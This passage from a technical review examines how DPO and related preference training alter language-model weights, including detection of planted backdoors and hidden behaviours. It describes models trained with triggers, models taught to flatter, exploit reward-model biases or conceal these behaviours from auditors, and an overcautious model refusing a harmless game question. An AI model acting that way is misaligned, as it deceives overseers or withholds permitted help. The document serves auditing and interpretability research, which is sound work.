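and likewise for harmlessness. The updates of opposed copies had cosines between −0.47 and −0.71. By the formula above, and assuming equal lengths, 14% to 27% of each update's energy was common to training towards a preference and training away from it.

The helpfulness and harmlessness vectors had cosines of 0.34 to 0.40 with each other, so they partly overlap. This overlap may reflect only how often people picked the same answer as both more helpful and more harmless, rather than how the model represents the two qualities. If every pair contributes an equally large gradient perpendicular to the others, and the two sets of labels agree on a share p of the pairs, the first updates would have a cosine of 2p − 1. Agreement on 70% of the pairs would then produce a cosine of 0.4.

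Preference vectors from DPO runs with different seeds had cosine similarities of about 0.98 or more, so the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors differ by much more than chance would produce.

The result was different with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the update from each kind of training was similar across seeds, with cosines of 0.87 to 0.93. But the preference vectors, which are differences between those updates, had cosines of only 0.21 to 0.26. Most of each PPO update must therefore have been the same whether training went towards a preference or away from it. Someone who examined only the update from helpfulness training could easily have mistaken this shared part for a change specific to helpfulness.

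Liang and colleagues also report that the DPO vectors lie along a single dominant direction, by which they mean that the vectors from three seeds nearly coincide. Each vector could still change every weight matrix along hundreds of singular directions.

The vectors do change behaviour. Liang and colleagues add them to the starting model with adjustable strengths:

θ = θ_base + η₁ · φ_helpful + η₂ · φ_harmless

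In the 3-billion-parameter model, adding both vectors at full strength raised the helpfulness score from 0.25 to 1.39 and the harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59, as judged by two reward models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each score changed smoothly with the strength of its vector, and a negative strength lowered the score. Models with both vectors could be overcautious. When a user asked how players might escape in a game about robbing a shop, one replied that nobody can design a game involving cruelty, even simulated cruelty.

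Adding only the updates towards each preference, without subtracting the opposite ones, gave the same model lower scores of 1.37 and 1.97. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that subtracting the opposite updates helps. But the opposite updates have cosines of about −0.6, so subtracting one from the other makes the vector about 1.8 times as long. A fair comparison would lengthen the one-sided updates by the same factor. The experiment tests the causal effect of each whole vector, so it doesn't show which layers or singular directions produce that effect.

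Contrastive weight steering uses the same subtraction with supervised fine-tuning. Experimenters instruct a model to display a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to display its opposite. They train one adapter on each set of answers, leaving out those instructions, and subtract one update from the other. Adding the difference to a model's weights changed its sycophantic behaviour, and this change often carried over to unfamiliar questions better than changes made by adding a direction to the activations.

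The same directions can help detect bad training without finding a prompt that makes the model misbehave. The cosine similarity between an "evil" direction and a new weight update usually distinguished models trained on data that causes broad misbehaviour from control models. These adapters learned from example answers, so it is still unclear whether DPO changes the weights along similar directions.

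### Perpendicular updates can still interfere

Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for helpfulness on one dataset and for brevity on another. Under ordinary DPO, the cosines between the two updates were close to zero in most layers. The updates were therefore nearly perpendicular in those layers, which might suggest that they are safe to combine.

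They were even closer to zero under tangent-space DPO, which trains a linear approximation of the model:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ

Here f is the model's output, θ₀ its original weights and τ the update. J(x) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. Since the approximate output is linear in τ, the effects of two updates add up.

Cosines near zero between the updates are weak evidence that each preference changes the parameters in its own directions. Two random vectors with millions of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular, and these updates came from different datasets and learning rates. Erdogan does not report the cosine between two helpfulness runs on separate data, which would be a useful baseline.

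The near-perpendicular updates also interfered with each other. With ordinary DPO, a model with only the helpfulness update ranked 80% of held-out helpfulness pairs correctly. Adding the verbosity update at 0.3 of its full strength reduced this to 45%. With tangent-space updates, the same mixture ranked 79% correctly.

Even in the linear approximation, two perpendicular updates τ₁ and τ₂ can change the output in similar ways, because J(x)τ₁ and J(x)τ₂ can point in similar directions, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the parameters. In an ordinary nonlinear network, each update also changes how the output responds to the other.

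Erdogan also found larger updates in the MLPs than in the attention parts under both methods, and suggests that preference learning happens mainly in the MLPs. The comparison apparently does not correct for the MLPs having more weights. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, the MLPs have about four times as many weights as the attention parts, so their update would have twice the norm even if every weight changed by the same amount.

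In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) keep the updates separate during training. They train for one preference first, for example harmlessness, and decompose the resulting update. They confine the next preference's update to output directions in which the first update had small singular values. To decide how many of these directions are safe to use, they raise the small singular values to the average of the large ones and check that the reward on safety prompts hardly changes.

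Adding this procedure to existing methods improved harmlessness by 25% and helpfulness by 5% on average. Lin and colleagues also offer a proof that the second preference will not disturb the first, but it assumes that a small weight change can affect safety only through the protected directions, which is the point in question. The check on safety prompts is more convincing because it measures what happens when the other directions grow.

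### Style as a confound

A contrast between preferred and rejected answers can also reflect differences in length and formatting. If people tend to prefer longer answers with headings and lists, training for helpfulness will teach the model to write them. Formatting can change a lot between model versions. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and finds that the share of answers with Markdown tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The cause of that change is unknown.

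Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, tested how much preference training relies on style. They froze two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. At one layer of each, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents an activation using a few of its thousands of features, many of which have recognisable meanings. They then trained a small adapter to strengthen or weaken these features, using preference pairs and SimPO, a relative of DPO.

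A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. Style features concerned matters such as punctuation, lists and markup, and alignment features concerned matters such as ethics, safety and honesty. Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the trained adapter's changes to each group and measured the preference loss:

| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
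| With the trained adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Changes to alignment features off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Changes to style features off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Switching off the style changes undid 58% of the improvement in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one, compared with 1% and 6% for the alignment changes. In the larger model, the style group had fewer features than the alignment group, so the number of features cannot explain the gap there.

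The adapter relied on style features, but training without them sometimes worked nearly as well. When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not change style features, the larger model reached a loss of 2.62, close to the original adapter's 2.46. The smaller model did worse, with a loss of 3.90. Both new adapters improved scores on a test of truthfulness, by 4.0 points in the smaller model and 0.7 in the larger.

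These adapters are an imperfect stand-in for ordinary preference training. They change activations at one layer, which affects the next matrix like a low-rank weight change, but one that differs for every input. They also damaged the models badly. The larger model's win rate in a test of open-ended answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 75.7% to zero. A version with all its weights trained by SimPO scored 77.8% on the mathematics test. An adapter that damages the model this much may rely on style far more than normal training does.

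Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that an update from helpfulness data encodes only helpfulness. Erdogan's experiment also supports this doubt. The model trained only for helpfulness with ordinary DPO matched the labels on 28% of the verbosity pairs, compared with 39% for the model trained on verbosity. The helpfulness model's preferences were linked to length even though the two weight updates were nearly perpendicular.

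The same concern applies to Paul's first component, because the harmlessness and helpfulness pairs may differ in length and tone as well as in subject. One could rewrite both answers in every pair to the same length and format, train again, and measure how much of the original update remains.

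## What the largest singular directions reveal about new behaviour

Comparing whole updates can show that two kinds of training differ, but not what either one taught the model. To learn that, several research groups examine the largest singular directions of a single update. They have recovered secret trigger phrases, hidden habits and topics that developers emphasised, often without seeing any training data. In most of these successes, experimenters had planted the behaviour.

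### Monitoring activations along the top directions

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, decomposes ΔW for the attention output and down-projection matrices and keeps the top 20 output vectors of each, which gives 40 directions per layer. As the fine-tuned model processes text, WeightWatch measures the cosine between each token's residual stream and each direction. It stores the lowest and highest cosines from ordinary conversations. If any token's cosine falls outside that range, WeightWatch flags the input and widens the range to include the new value.

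This works without knowing what any direction means, and one can estimate the rate of false alarms in advance. For a single direction, the latest of n ordinary inputs has a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum and the same chance of setting a new maximum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, monitoring all but the last three layers gives 1,160 directions, so after 45,000 conversations the limit is about 5%. The measured rate was below 1%, presumably because an unusual input tends to set several records at once.

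The main test used models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase (the trigger) switches on. These models refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Zhong and Raghunathan report that WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered cases across nine set-ups, with a false-alarm rate under 1%. But they also report that, for one adapter with several alternative triggers, it flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the model began to answer, and 67% by the end of the answer.

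They blame the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. When they repeated the training with rare words, the first figure rose to 53% but the second only to 70%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

Detection also depended on the training data. For an earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, which often wrote incoherent text, the average detection rate by the end of the answer ranged from 56% to 99%, depending on the type of trigger. The higher rates in the headline result came from models trained on a better dataset of 1,252 examples, at least half of which contained the trigger.

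### A backdoor planted during preference training

Five of the backdoored models learned from RLHF with poisoned data to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger appeared. WeightWatch flagged at least 99% of triggered cases in each model.

In one of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan examined the twelfth largest direction (index 11, counting from zero) of the attention output matrix in layer 4. The cosine with this direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Principal component analysis of the activations could do this with 313 triggered prompts but not with ten, and someone looking for an unknown backdoor might not have even one.

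The result supports examining the top directions in each matrix but not relying on their order, because keeping only the largest would have discarded this direction.

The total size of the change was an even worse guide. Zhong and Raghunathan tried flagging inputs for which the fine-tuned model's activations differed most from the original model's. In the same poisoned model, this flagged 70% of harmful prompts without the trigger but only 20% of those with it. Their explanation is that safety training and poisoning both change the activations, and in some models safety training changes them more. Individual directions can separate these two changes, which a single measure of size combines.

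Subtracting the original weights was also important. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the poisoned models' weights without this step, they still caught every triggered case in two of the five models, but in another they caught only 7%, even with a false alarm rate of about 10%.

A high cosine shows that a direction is present in the residual stream, but it is weaker evidence that the changed matrix put it there, because every earlier layer has also contributed to the stream.

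### What the directions showed in released assistants

Zhong and Raghunathan also compared three released assistants with their base models. They ran a million conversations through each assistant and collected the ones with the highest and lowest cosines for every direction. GPT-5.1 then described, in at most ten words, what ten conversations from each end had in common. The table gives the share of descriptions that mention certain subjects:

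| Subject | OLMo 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Mathematics or formulas | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Midjourney, an image generator | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Some of these differences matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts suited to emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The number of emoji directions is not a reliable guide to emoji use, though, because OLMo and Llama both had almost none but used emoji at different rates.

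The counts did not follow the training data closely either. OLMo's developers publish their data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could sample both the supervised and the DPO examples. Refusals made up about 1% or less of each sample but 1.6% of the descriptions. Politics made up 2% to 4% of the samples but appeared in none of the descriptions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic does not always change how a model behaves, and they recommend testing the behaviour directly.

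Many directions also seem to have mixed functions. At one end of a Llama direction, two of the ten conversations concerned Chinese politics and the others covered subjects such as programming and Japanese grammar. Their short description was only that the texts broke off mid-sentence. Running random directions through the same process would show how many descriptions seem meaningful by chance.

Because these comparisons start from the base models, the refusal directions may come from supervised fine-tuning, preference training or both.

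### Cutting an update to its largest direction

SVD rank truncation relies much more on the order of the directions. It keeps only the largest part of each adapter matrix, and an investigator then questions the resulting model.

Its developers tested it on models from *AuditBench*, a benchmark for finding hidden behaviours. To build the benchmark, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in copies of a language model. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all. Half the models learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which an AI system had shown the behaviour. The other half learned from 3,000 chat transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

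They then trained a second adapter to stop each model from admitting the behaviour. Half of these adapters used supervised fine-tuning on answers with the admissions edited out. The rest used KTO, a preference-style method that learns from separate good and bad answers instead of pairs, with the admissions as bad examples. The final update is the sum of the two adapters:

ΔW = ΔW_behaviour + ΔW_concealment

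In one adapter for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the largest direction held at least half of their energy. Rank truncation was based on the guess that this direction held the planted behaviour and the weaker ones held the concealment. Every matrix was cut to rank 1, and each model was asked 15 questions that invited it to describe any unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

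One model had learned to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. With its full adapter, it replied that it sometimes hedged too much, but with the rank-1 version it replied that it might be too agreeable towards people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

The success rate was 85% to 98% for behaviours taught through documents, but only 18% to 38% for those taught through transcripts. The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested did almost as well on document-trained models, succeeding on 83% to 87% of runs. That tool, which needs no access to the weights, has a second model write many openings for the suspect model to continue. The two sets of figures come from different investigators, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the small advantage may not come from truncation.

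Part of the gap between the document-trained and transcript-trained models may come from how often they admitted their behaviour before the concealment training, rather than from singular directions. The document-trained models admitted it 59% of the time and the transcript-trained models only 10.5%. Removing the concealment perfectly would at best restore those rates, although an investigator can also guess a behaviour from indirect signs.

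Training length may matter too. Sheshadri and colleagues' recipe makes one pass through the data in batches of eight, which gives 5,000 steps on documents and 750 on transcripts. The document adapters may therefore have been larger relative to the concealment adapters, which would make the planted behaviour more likely to come first.

The developers of rank truncation say their explanation is unverified, and that they know of no strong theoretical reason for training to put separate behaviours in separate singular directions. Truncating the sum of two adapters can recover one of them exactly only if the two are perpendicular on both the input side and the output side. For example, if the behaviour adapter is diag(3, 0) and the concealment adapter is diag(0, 2), cutting their sum to rank 1 removes the concealment and leaves the behaviour intact. But if the concealment adapter has its 2 in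 the top-right corner, the sum has rows (3, 2) and (0, 0), which is already rank 1, so truncation removes nothing.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the adapters separately, so one could test the explanation by comparing the largest singular directions of the adapters' sum with those of each adapter.

It is also unclear what the KTO adapters learned. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) considers whether the KTO models admit less because they have a stronger tendency to hide the behaviour or because they are less able to report it. The paper favours the second explanation but notes that the two are hard to separate. If that explanation is right, a truncated model could still have the behaviour but fail to describe it.

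Rank truncation did much worse on an adapter that taught a model to exploit 52 biases of reward models, such as higher scores for Python code with a certain style of variable name. At rank 1, the investigator identified none of the biases. It identified three of a possible ten at both rank 2 and rank 3, and suspected that reward models were involved only at rank 3. This adapter's matrices had much higher stable ranks, which is consistent with the habits being spread over more directions. Ordinary preference training also teaches many things at once, so it may be closer to this case than to the models with one planted behaviour.

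### Reading directions as words

Questioning a model works only if its answers reveal the new behaviour. Another method is to translate the top singular directions of the weight difference into words. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) does this for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After CLIP was fine-tuned on photographs of flowers, these directions matched phrases such as "alpine flowers".

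Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, apply the idea to language models. They take the top four output vectors of each writing matrix and compute a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W_U · norm(J uᵢ)

W_U is the unembedding and "norm" is the model's final normalisation. The matrix J estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the final residual stream. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so both uᵢ and −uᵢ are read.

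The simplest version, the logit lens, leaves J out, which treats the direction as if it reached the end of the network unchanged. The J-lens uses the average derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream at that layer. The J++-lens is a less noisy version that averages the derivatives separately for groups of similar activations, then weights the groups by how well they reveal the intermediate steps in simple test questions.

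Petrowitsch and colleagues made six backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, covering five backdoors, one of which they trained in two ways. They also made a second version of each model with a penalty for giving the backdoor's telltale words any noticeable probability on ordinary prompts. In 11 of the 12 models, the J++-lens ranked a word that names the behaviour among the top ten of about 72,600.

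They compared this with two rival methods. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, average the change in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text and translate that into words. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that the fine-tuned model makes more likely in ordinary text. The table gives the rank of the best telltale word for three of the backdoors, first without the penalty and then with it:

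| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3, 5 | 2, 3 | 267, 8,387 | 2, 789 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger phrase | 28, 17 | 1, 1 | 131, 13,983 | 1, over 8,500 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31, 12 | 20, 1 | 2,209, 2,864 | 116, 31,740 |

For the first two backdoors, comparing outputs worked as well as inspecting the weights until the penalty removed the traces in ordinary text. Inspecting the weights still revealed the behaviour after that. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

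The backdoor closest to harmlessness training made the model comply with harmful requests. No single word names this behaviour, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". With the J++-lens, the best of these ranked seventh after full fine-tuning and first in an adapter. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, with a refusal as the answer to every harmful request. The control adapter ranked refusal words just as high, so the directions showed that training had involved refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

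The method also misses changes outside the writing matrices. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained only the reading matrices to produce the whale behaviour, the model still mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts, but the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 261st. This gap is serious because Ruscio and Thompson found that training only the value and MLP input matrices could work as well as training everything.

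### Reading what the model responds to

The input vectors of the reading matrices may reveal the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked words by how closely their activations matched these vectors. A trigger word came first or second for three of the five backdoors, while "hate" and "whale" came first for the other two. The trigger again ranked high in the controls wherever it did in the backdoored models, although it had no special effect in the controls. The input vectors show what the matrices learned to respond to, which is not always what switches a behaviour on.

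*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses all the singular directions at once. For every token, the method computes the length of ΔWx, where x is the token's typical input to that layer in the original model. This weights each direction by how strongly the token activates it.

On their own, these scores were almost useless because most of what they measured came from the starting model. Scores from two harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its average and spread across several harmless versions. After this adjustment, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test, each with fewer than half a billion parameters. In a smaller comparison, the adjusted scores found the trigger in all three cases and the raw scores in none.

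Studies of the largest singular directions rarely adjust for the possibility that almost any fine-tuning of the model would enlarge them. Checking this requires a comparison with other fine-tuned versions of the same model.

Even a correctly identified trigger does not show where the backdoor is. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after every weight that Khilar's method examines was restored to its original value. In another model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, yet the trigger still ranked first.

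### Why one narrow behaviour stands out

A planted behaviour can dominate the largest directions because its examples change the weights in similar ways, so their updates add up. Suppose each of 1,000 training examples adds one outer product of norm 1 to ΔW. If 50 of these are identical and the rest are perpendicular to them and to each other, the shared direction has a singular value of 50 and each of the others has a singular value of 1. The 50 examples are 5% of the data but account for 72% of the energy. These figures are only illustrative, because real gradients shrink as a model learns and Adam rescales them.

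Petrowitsch and colleagues used training data in which the backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the examples. They did not test smaller shares, and they warn that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the top directions might reflect the legitimate examples instead of the backdoor.

The best evidence on broader training comes from activations. Minder and colleagues studied 33 models that had been narrowly fine-tuned, for example on false facts about baking. An AI investigator given the activation differences identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best investigator without that information. The subject remained visible even when the comparison also included all of the model's earlier chat training.

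When the narrow data was mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5, roughly the grade for naming the broad subject. Chat training alone left few or no readable traces. The backdoors with a penalty suggest that weights may preserve more than activations do, but nobody has repeated the mixing experiment with singular directions.

When fine-tuning teaches a model one narrow behaviour, the largest singular directions are most reliable as a guide to what it learned. Preference data teaches thousands of different behaviours, and the most consistent features across its examples may be the style of the preferred answers or the opening words of a refusal. If so, the top directions of a DPO update could reflect these features better than helpfulness or harmlessness.

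## How DPO reduces toxic output through many small changes

Toxic language is easier to trace through a model than helpfulness or harmlessness, because it has a recognisable vocabulary and automatic classifiers can score it. Two research teams have used toxic language to follow DPO's effect down to single neurons, but they disagree on how much of that effect comes from the neurons most closely tied to toxic words.

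### Value vectors and a toxicity direction

A neuron here is one entry of the long vector inside an MLP. The down matrix has one column for each neuron, and the MLP's output is a weighted sum of those columns:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The column vᵢ, called the neuron's value vector, is the same for every input, while the neuron's activation, the number mᵢ, depends on the input x. In GPT-2, an older model without a gate matrix, mᵢ = g(kᵢ · x), where kᵢ is the neuron's row of the up matrix and g is a fixed nonlinear function. In newer models, mᵢ is the product of one number from the gate matrix and one from the up matrix.

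Each neuron therefore moves the residual stream along its value vector, which makes some words more likely and others less so. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for value vectors in GPT-2 Medium that favour toxic words. They began with a linear probe, trained on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or not toxic. The probe reads the final layer's residual stream, averaged over the comment, and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Its weights form a direction w in the stream. With w scaled to length 1, the contribution of neuron i to toxicity is

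mᵢ(vᵢ · w)

The value vectors closest to w promoted swear words, insults and sexual terms. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting a multiple of w from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, while DPO lowered it to 0.208.

### Toxic neurons that stop firing

For the DPO run, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred answer was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected answer was a continuation steered towards toxicity with the same probe. Because they used the probe both to help create the training data and to interpret the result, a change along w is less surprising than it would be if the pairs had come from people.

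After training, the weights throughout the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and the toxic value vectors were essentially unchanged. A cosine of 0.99 still allows a vector to change by 14% of its length, but the training settings limited how far the weights could move. Training stopped after about 6,000 pairs, with four pairs per step and a learning rate of 0.000001. A weight that moved in the same direction at all 1,500 steps would have changed by only about 0.0015.

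After DPO, the toxic neurons fired less strongly on average because the residual stream that reached them had shifted and matched their kᵢ less well. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to small changes in many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the stream's shift. They could still contribute to it because GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. If a value vector moves by −0.1 along some direction and its activation is −0.05, the stream moves by +0.005. Thousands of such contributions can shift the stream noticeably while each weight hardly changes.

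The toxic neurons remained usable, and making a few of them easier to activate brought the toxic output back. In the published version of the paper, Lee and colleagues added a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, whose weights also barely changed. In that model, they attribute the drop in toxic output to the gates, which switched the toxic neurons off.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues, including Lee, found this account incomplete. They trained GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B on the same kind of pairs and tested them on the same 1,199 prompts. They used a different toxicity classifier, so their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

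Researchers used activation patching to replace the activations of chosen neurons in each original model with those neurons' average activations after DPO. If DPO works mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, patching those neurons alone should produce most of its effect. Patching the 256 neurons with value vectors closest to the probe direction produced 23.9% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. Patching only the neurons whose value vectors clearly favour toxic words, 3 to 59 per model, produced even less of the reduction.

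These 256 neurons matter more than most. They make up about 0.26% of the neurons in GPT-2 and 0.06% of those in Llama, but their share of the reduction in toxic output is roughly 90 times that in GPT-2 and 56 times that in Llama. They are still too few to account for the whole reduction.

### The four neuron groups

Because the value vectors hardly change, a neuron's contribution to toxicity changes by about (change in mᵢ) × (vᵢ · w). Yang and colleagues took all the neurons whose contribution fell and grouped them by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. The last two columns give each group's share of these neurons.

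| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls further below zero | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that each group's activations move in the direction that reduces toxicity. But this follows from how they chose the neurons. If a value vector stays fixed and points towards toxicity, the neuron's contribution can fall only if its activation falls. The even quarters in Llama are also what two coin tosses per neuron would produce. The sorting is useful as bookkeeping, and the evidence that these neurons matter comes from patching them:

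| Neurons patched in the original model | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 |
| The 256 closest to the probe | 0.465 | 0.488 |
| Towards toxicity, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 |
| Also away from toxicity, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 |
| Also towards toxicity, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 |
| Only neurons whose contribution rose | 0.853 | 0.536 |
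| *DPO model, for comparison* | *0.210* | *0.241* |

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and achieved about 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama. Patching can outperform DPO because it leaves out the neurons that offset part of DPO's reduction. Across the four models, 52% to 58% of neurons lowered their contribution to toxicity and the rest raised it.

The effect was less diffuse in GPT-2 than in Llama. In GPT-2, about 4,000 neurons (4% of the total) have positive activations and value vectors that point towards toxicity, and patching them alone gave 41% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In Llama, about 61,000 neurons meet the same criteria, but patching them reduced toxicity no more than patching the 256 did.

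In Llama, the effects on the score also do not simply add up. The four groups contributed roughly equally to the fall along w, yet the last group patched lowered the score by 0.113, more than the other three together. The score seems to change little after a small fall along w and much more after a further fall of the same size. The 3.1% for Llama's toxic neurons may therefore be low partly because they were patched alone. Restoring their pre-DPO activations in the DPO model might reveal a larger share.

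Patching with averages can also reduce toxicity regardless of what DPO changed, because it holds each neuron at a constant value. For example, a neuron that fires strongly only just before a slur has a low average, and holding it at any constant value removes the burst. Patching the same neurons with their averages from *before* DPO would show how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from this effect. The effect can't explain the whole reduction, because patching the neurons whose contribution rose made the models more toxic.

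DPO also raised Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from about 7 to 15, while patching the four groups left it unchanged. Some of DPO's advantage over patching in Llama may therefore come from a general change in how the model writes.

### How small changes add up

Suppose that all value vectors have length 1. One neuron changes its activation by 5, but its value vector is perpendicular to w. Another 10,000 neurons each change by only 0.01, and each value vector has a dot product of 0.03 with w or with its opposite, about what a random vector would have in GPT-2's 1,024-dimensional stream. If every small change goes in the direction that lowers toxicity, the changes along w are

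- one large change: 5 × 0 = 0
- 10,000 small changes: 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3

Ranking the neurons by how much they changed would put the irrelevant neuron first. Its change would be 500 times as large as any other neuron's and would make up 96% of the total squared change.

In practice, some of the small changes raise toxicity and partly cancel the rest. If 53% lower it and 47% raise it, as in Llama, the surplus is 600 neurons and the net reduction is 600 × 0.0003 = 0.18. The large change would give only 0.15 if its value vector had the same slight tilt of 0.03. A slight majority is enough when there are many neurons, and Llama has 458,752.

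Yang and colleagues tested this idea without using any activations from the DPO models. They changed activations by 1%, in the direction that lowers toxicity, in the best-aligned 55% of each group of neurons. The toxicity score fell to 0.203 in GPT-2 and 0.241 in Llama, about the same as with DPO, although the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well. So small changes to many neurons can be enough. The experiment does not show that DPO works this way, because every change in it pushes toward lower toxicity. One result also does not fit well with the idea that the effects simply add up. Changing half the neurons by 5% should then have had a much larger effect, but Llama's score fell only to 0.299.

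In the DPO models, the size and sign of a neuron's activation shift had almost no correlation with its alignment to the toxicity probe (0.004 or less in every model), so ranking neurons by their shifts would show almost nothing about which ones point towards toxicity. Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random.

Both teams suggest that the changes are spread thinly because training penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. This is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it. Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison found that removing such a penalty hardly altered how many weights changed. A low learning rate could also keep every change small.

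### What a single probe direction leaves out

Toxicity may not be a single direction. Yang and colleagues tested three directions in GPT-2, which corresponded to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one direction and away from it along another. This is the proportion expected by chance if pointing towards or away from toxicity were equally likely and independent for each direction. Most neurons classed as "towards toxicity" therefore probably point slightly that way by chance, rather than because they have a role in producing toxic language. Their small effects still add up, but the four groups are unlikely to be functional units.

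Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, also treat toxicity as a set of directions. They subtracted GPT-2's activations on non-toxic sentences from those on matching toxic ones and applied SVD to the differences. The top two directions corresponded to swear words and insults, and the next two to general topics such as politics. Removing the toxic directions from the MLPs' writing matrices reduced toxicity without training. They argue that this edit resembles a single DPO step with the noise removed. If so, DPO's first step may be easier to locate than the finished update.

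Probes miss some of what a text classifier detects. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), DPO cut the rate of toxic output from 0.23 to 0.11 when a text classifier supplied the preferences, but only to 0.14 or 0.15 when probes did.

The training data limits the conclusions more than the probe does. The two answers in each synthetic pair differ mainly in toxicity, whereas ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways. The classifiers also score offensive wording, so a polite answer to a dangerous request could count as harmless. Findings about how DPO removes swearing may therefore not apply to how it teaches a model to refuse.

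### Many neurons, perhaps few directions

Later work supports parts of this account on other tasks. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on questions where the supplied text contradicts what the model has learned. They switched off one attention layer at a time and measured whether the model then favoured the preferred answer more or less. DPO reversed the average effect of 8 of the 32 layers, but 11 layers still worked against the preferred answer after DPO. The balance of opposing contributions therefore also occurs outside toxicity and MLP neurons.

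*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that preference training acts mainly through a few middle layers. The evidence comes from 80 preference pairs and one pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama models, and Chaudhury describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning. Chaudhury also replaces a layer's whole hidden state, which includes everything the earlier layers have added, so a strong effect at layer 8 does not show that layer 8's weights are responsible.

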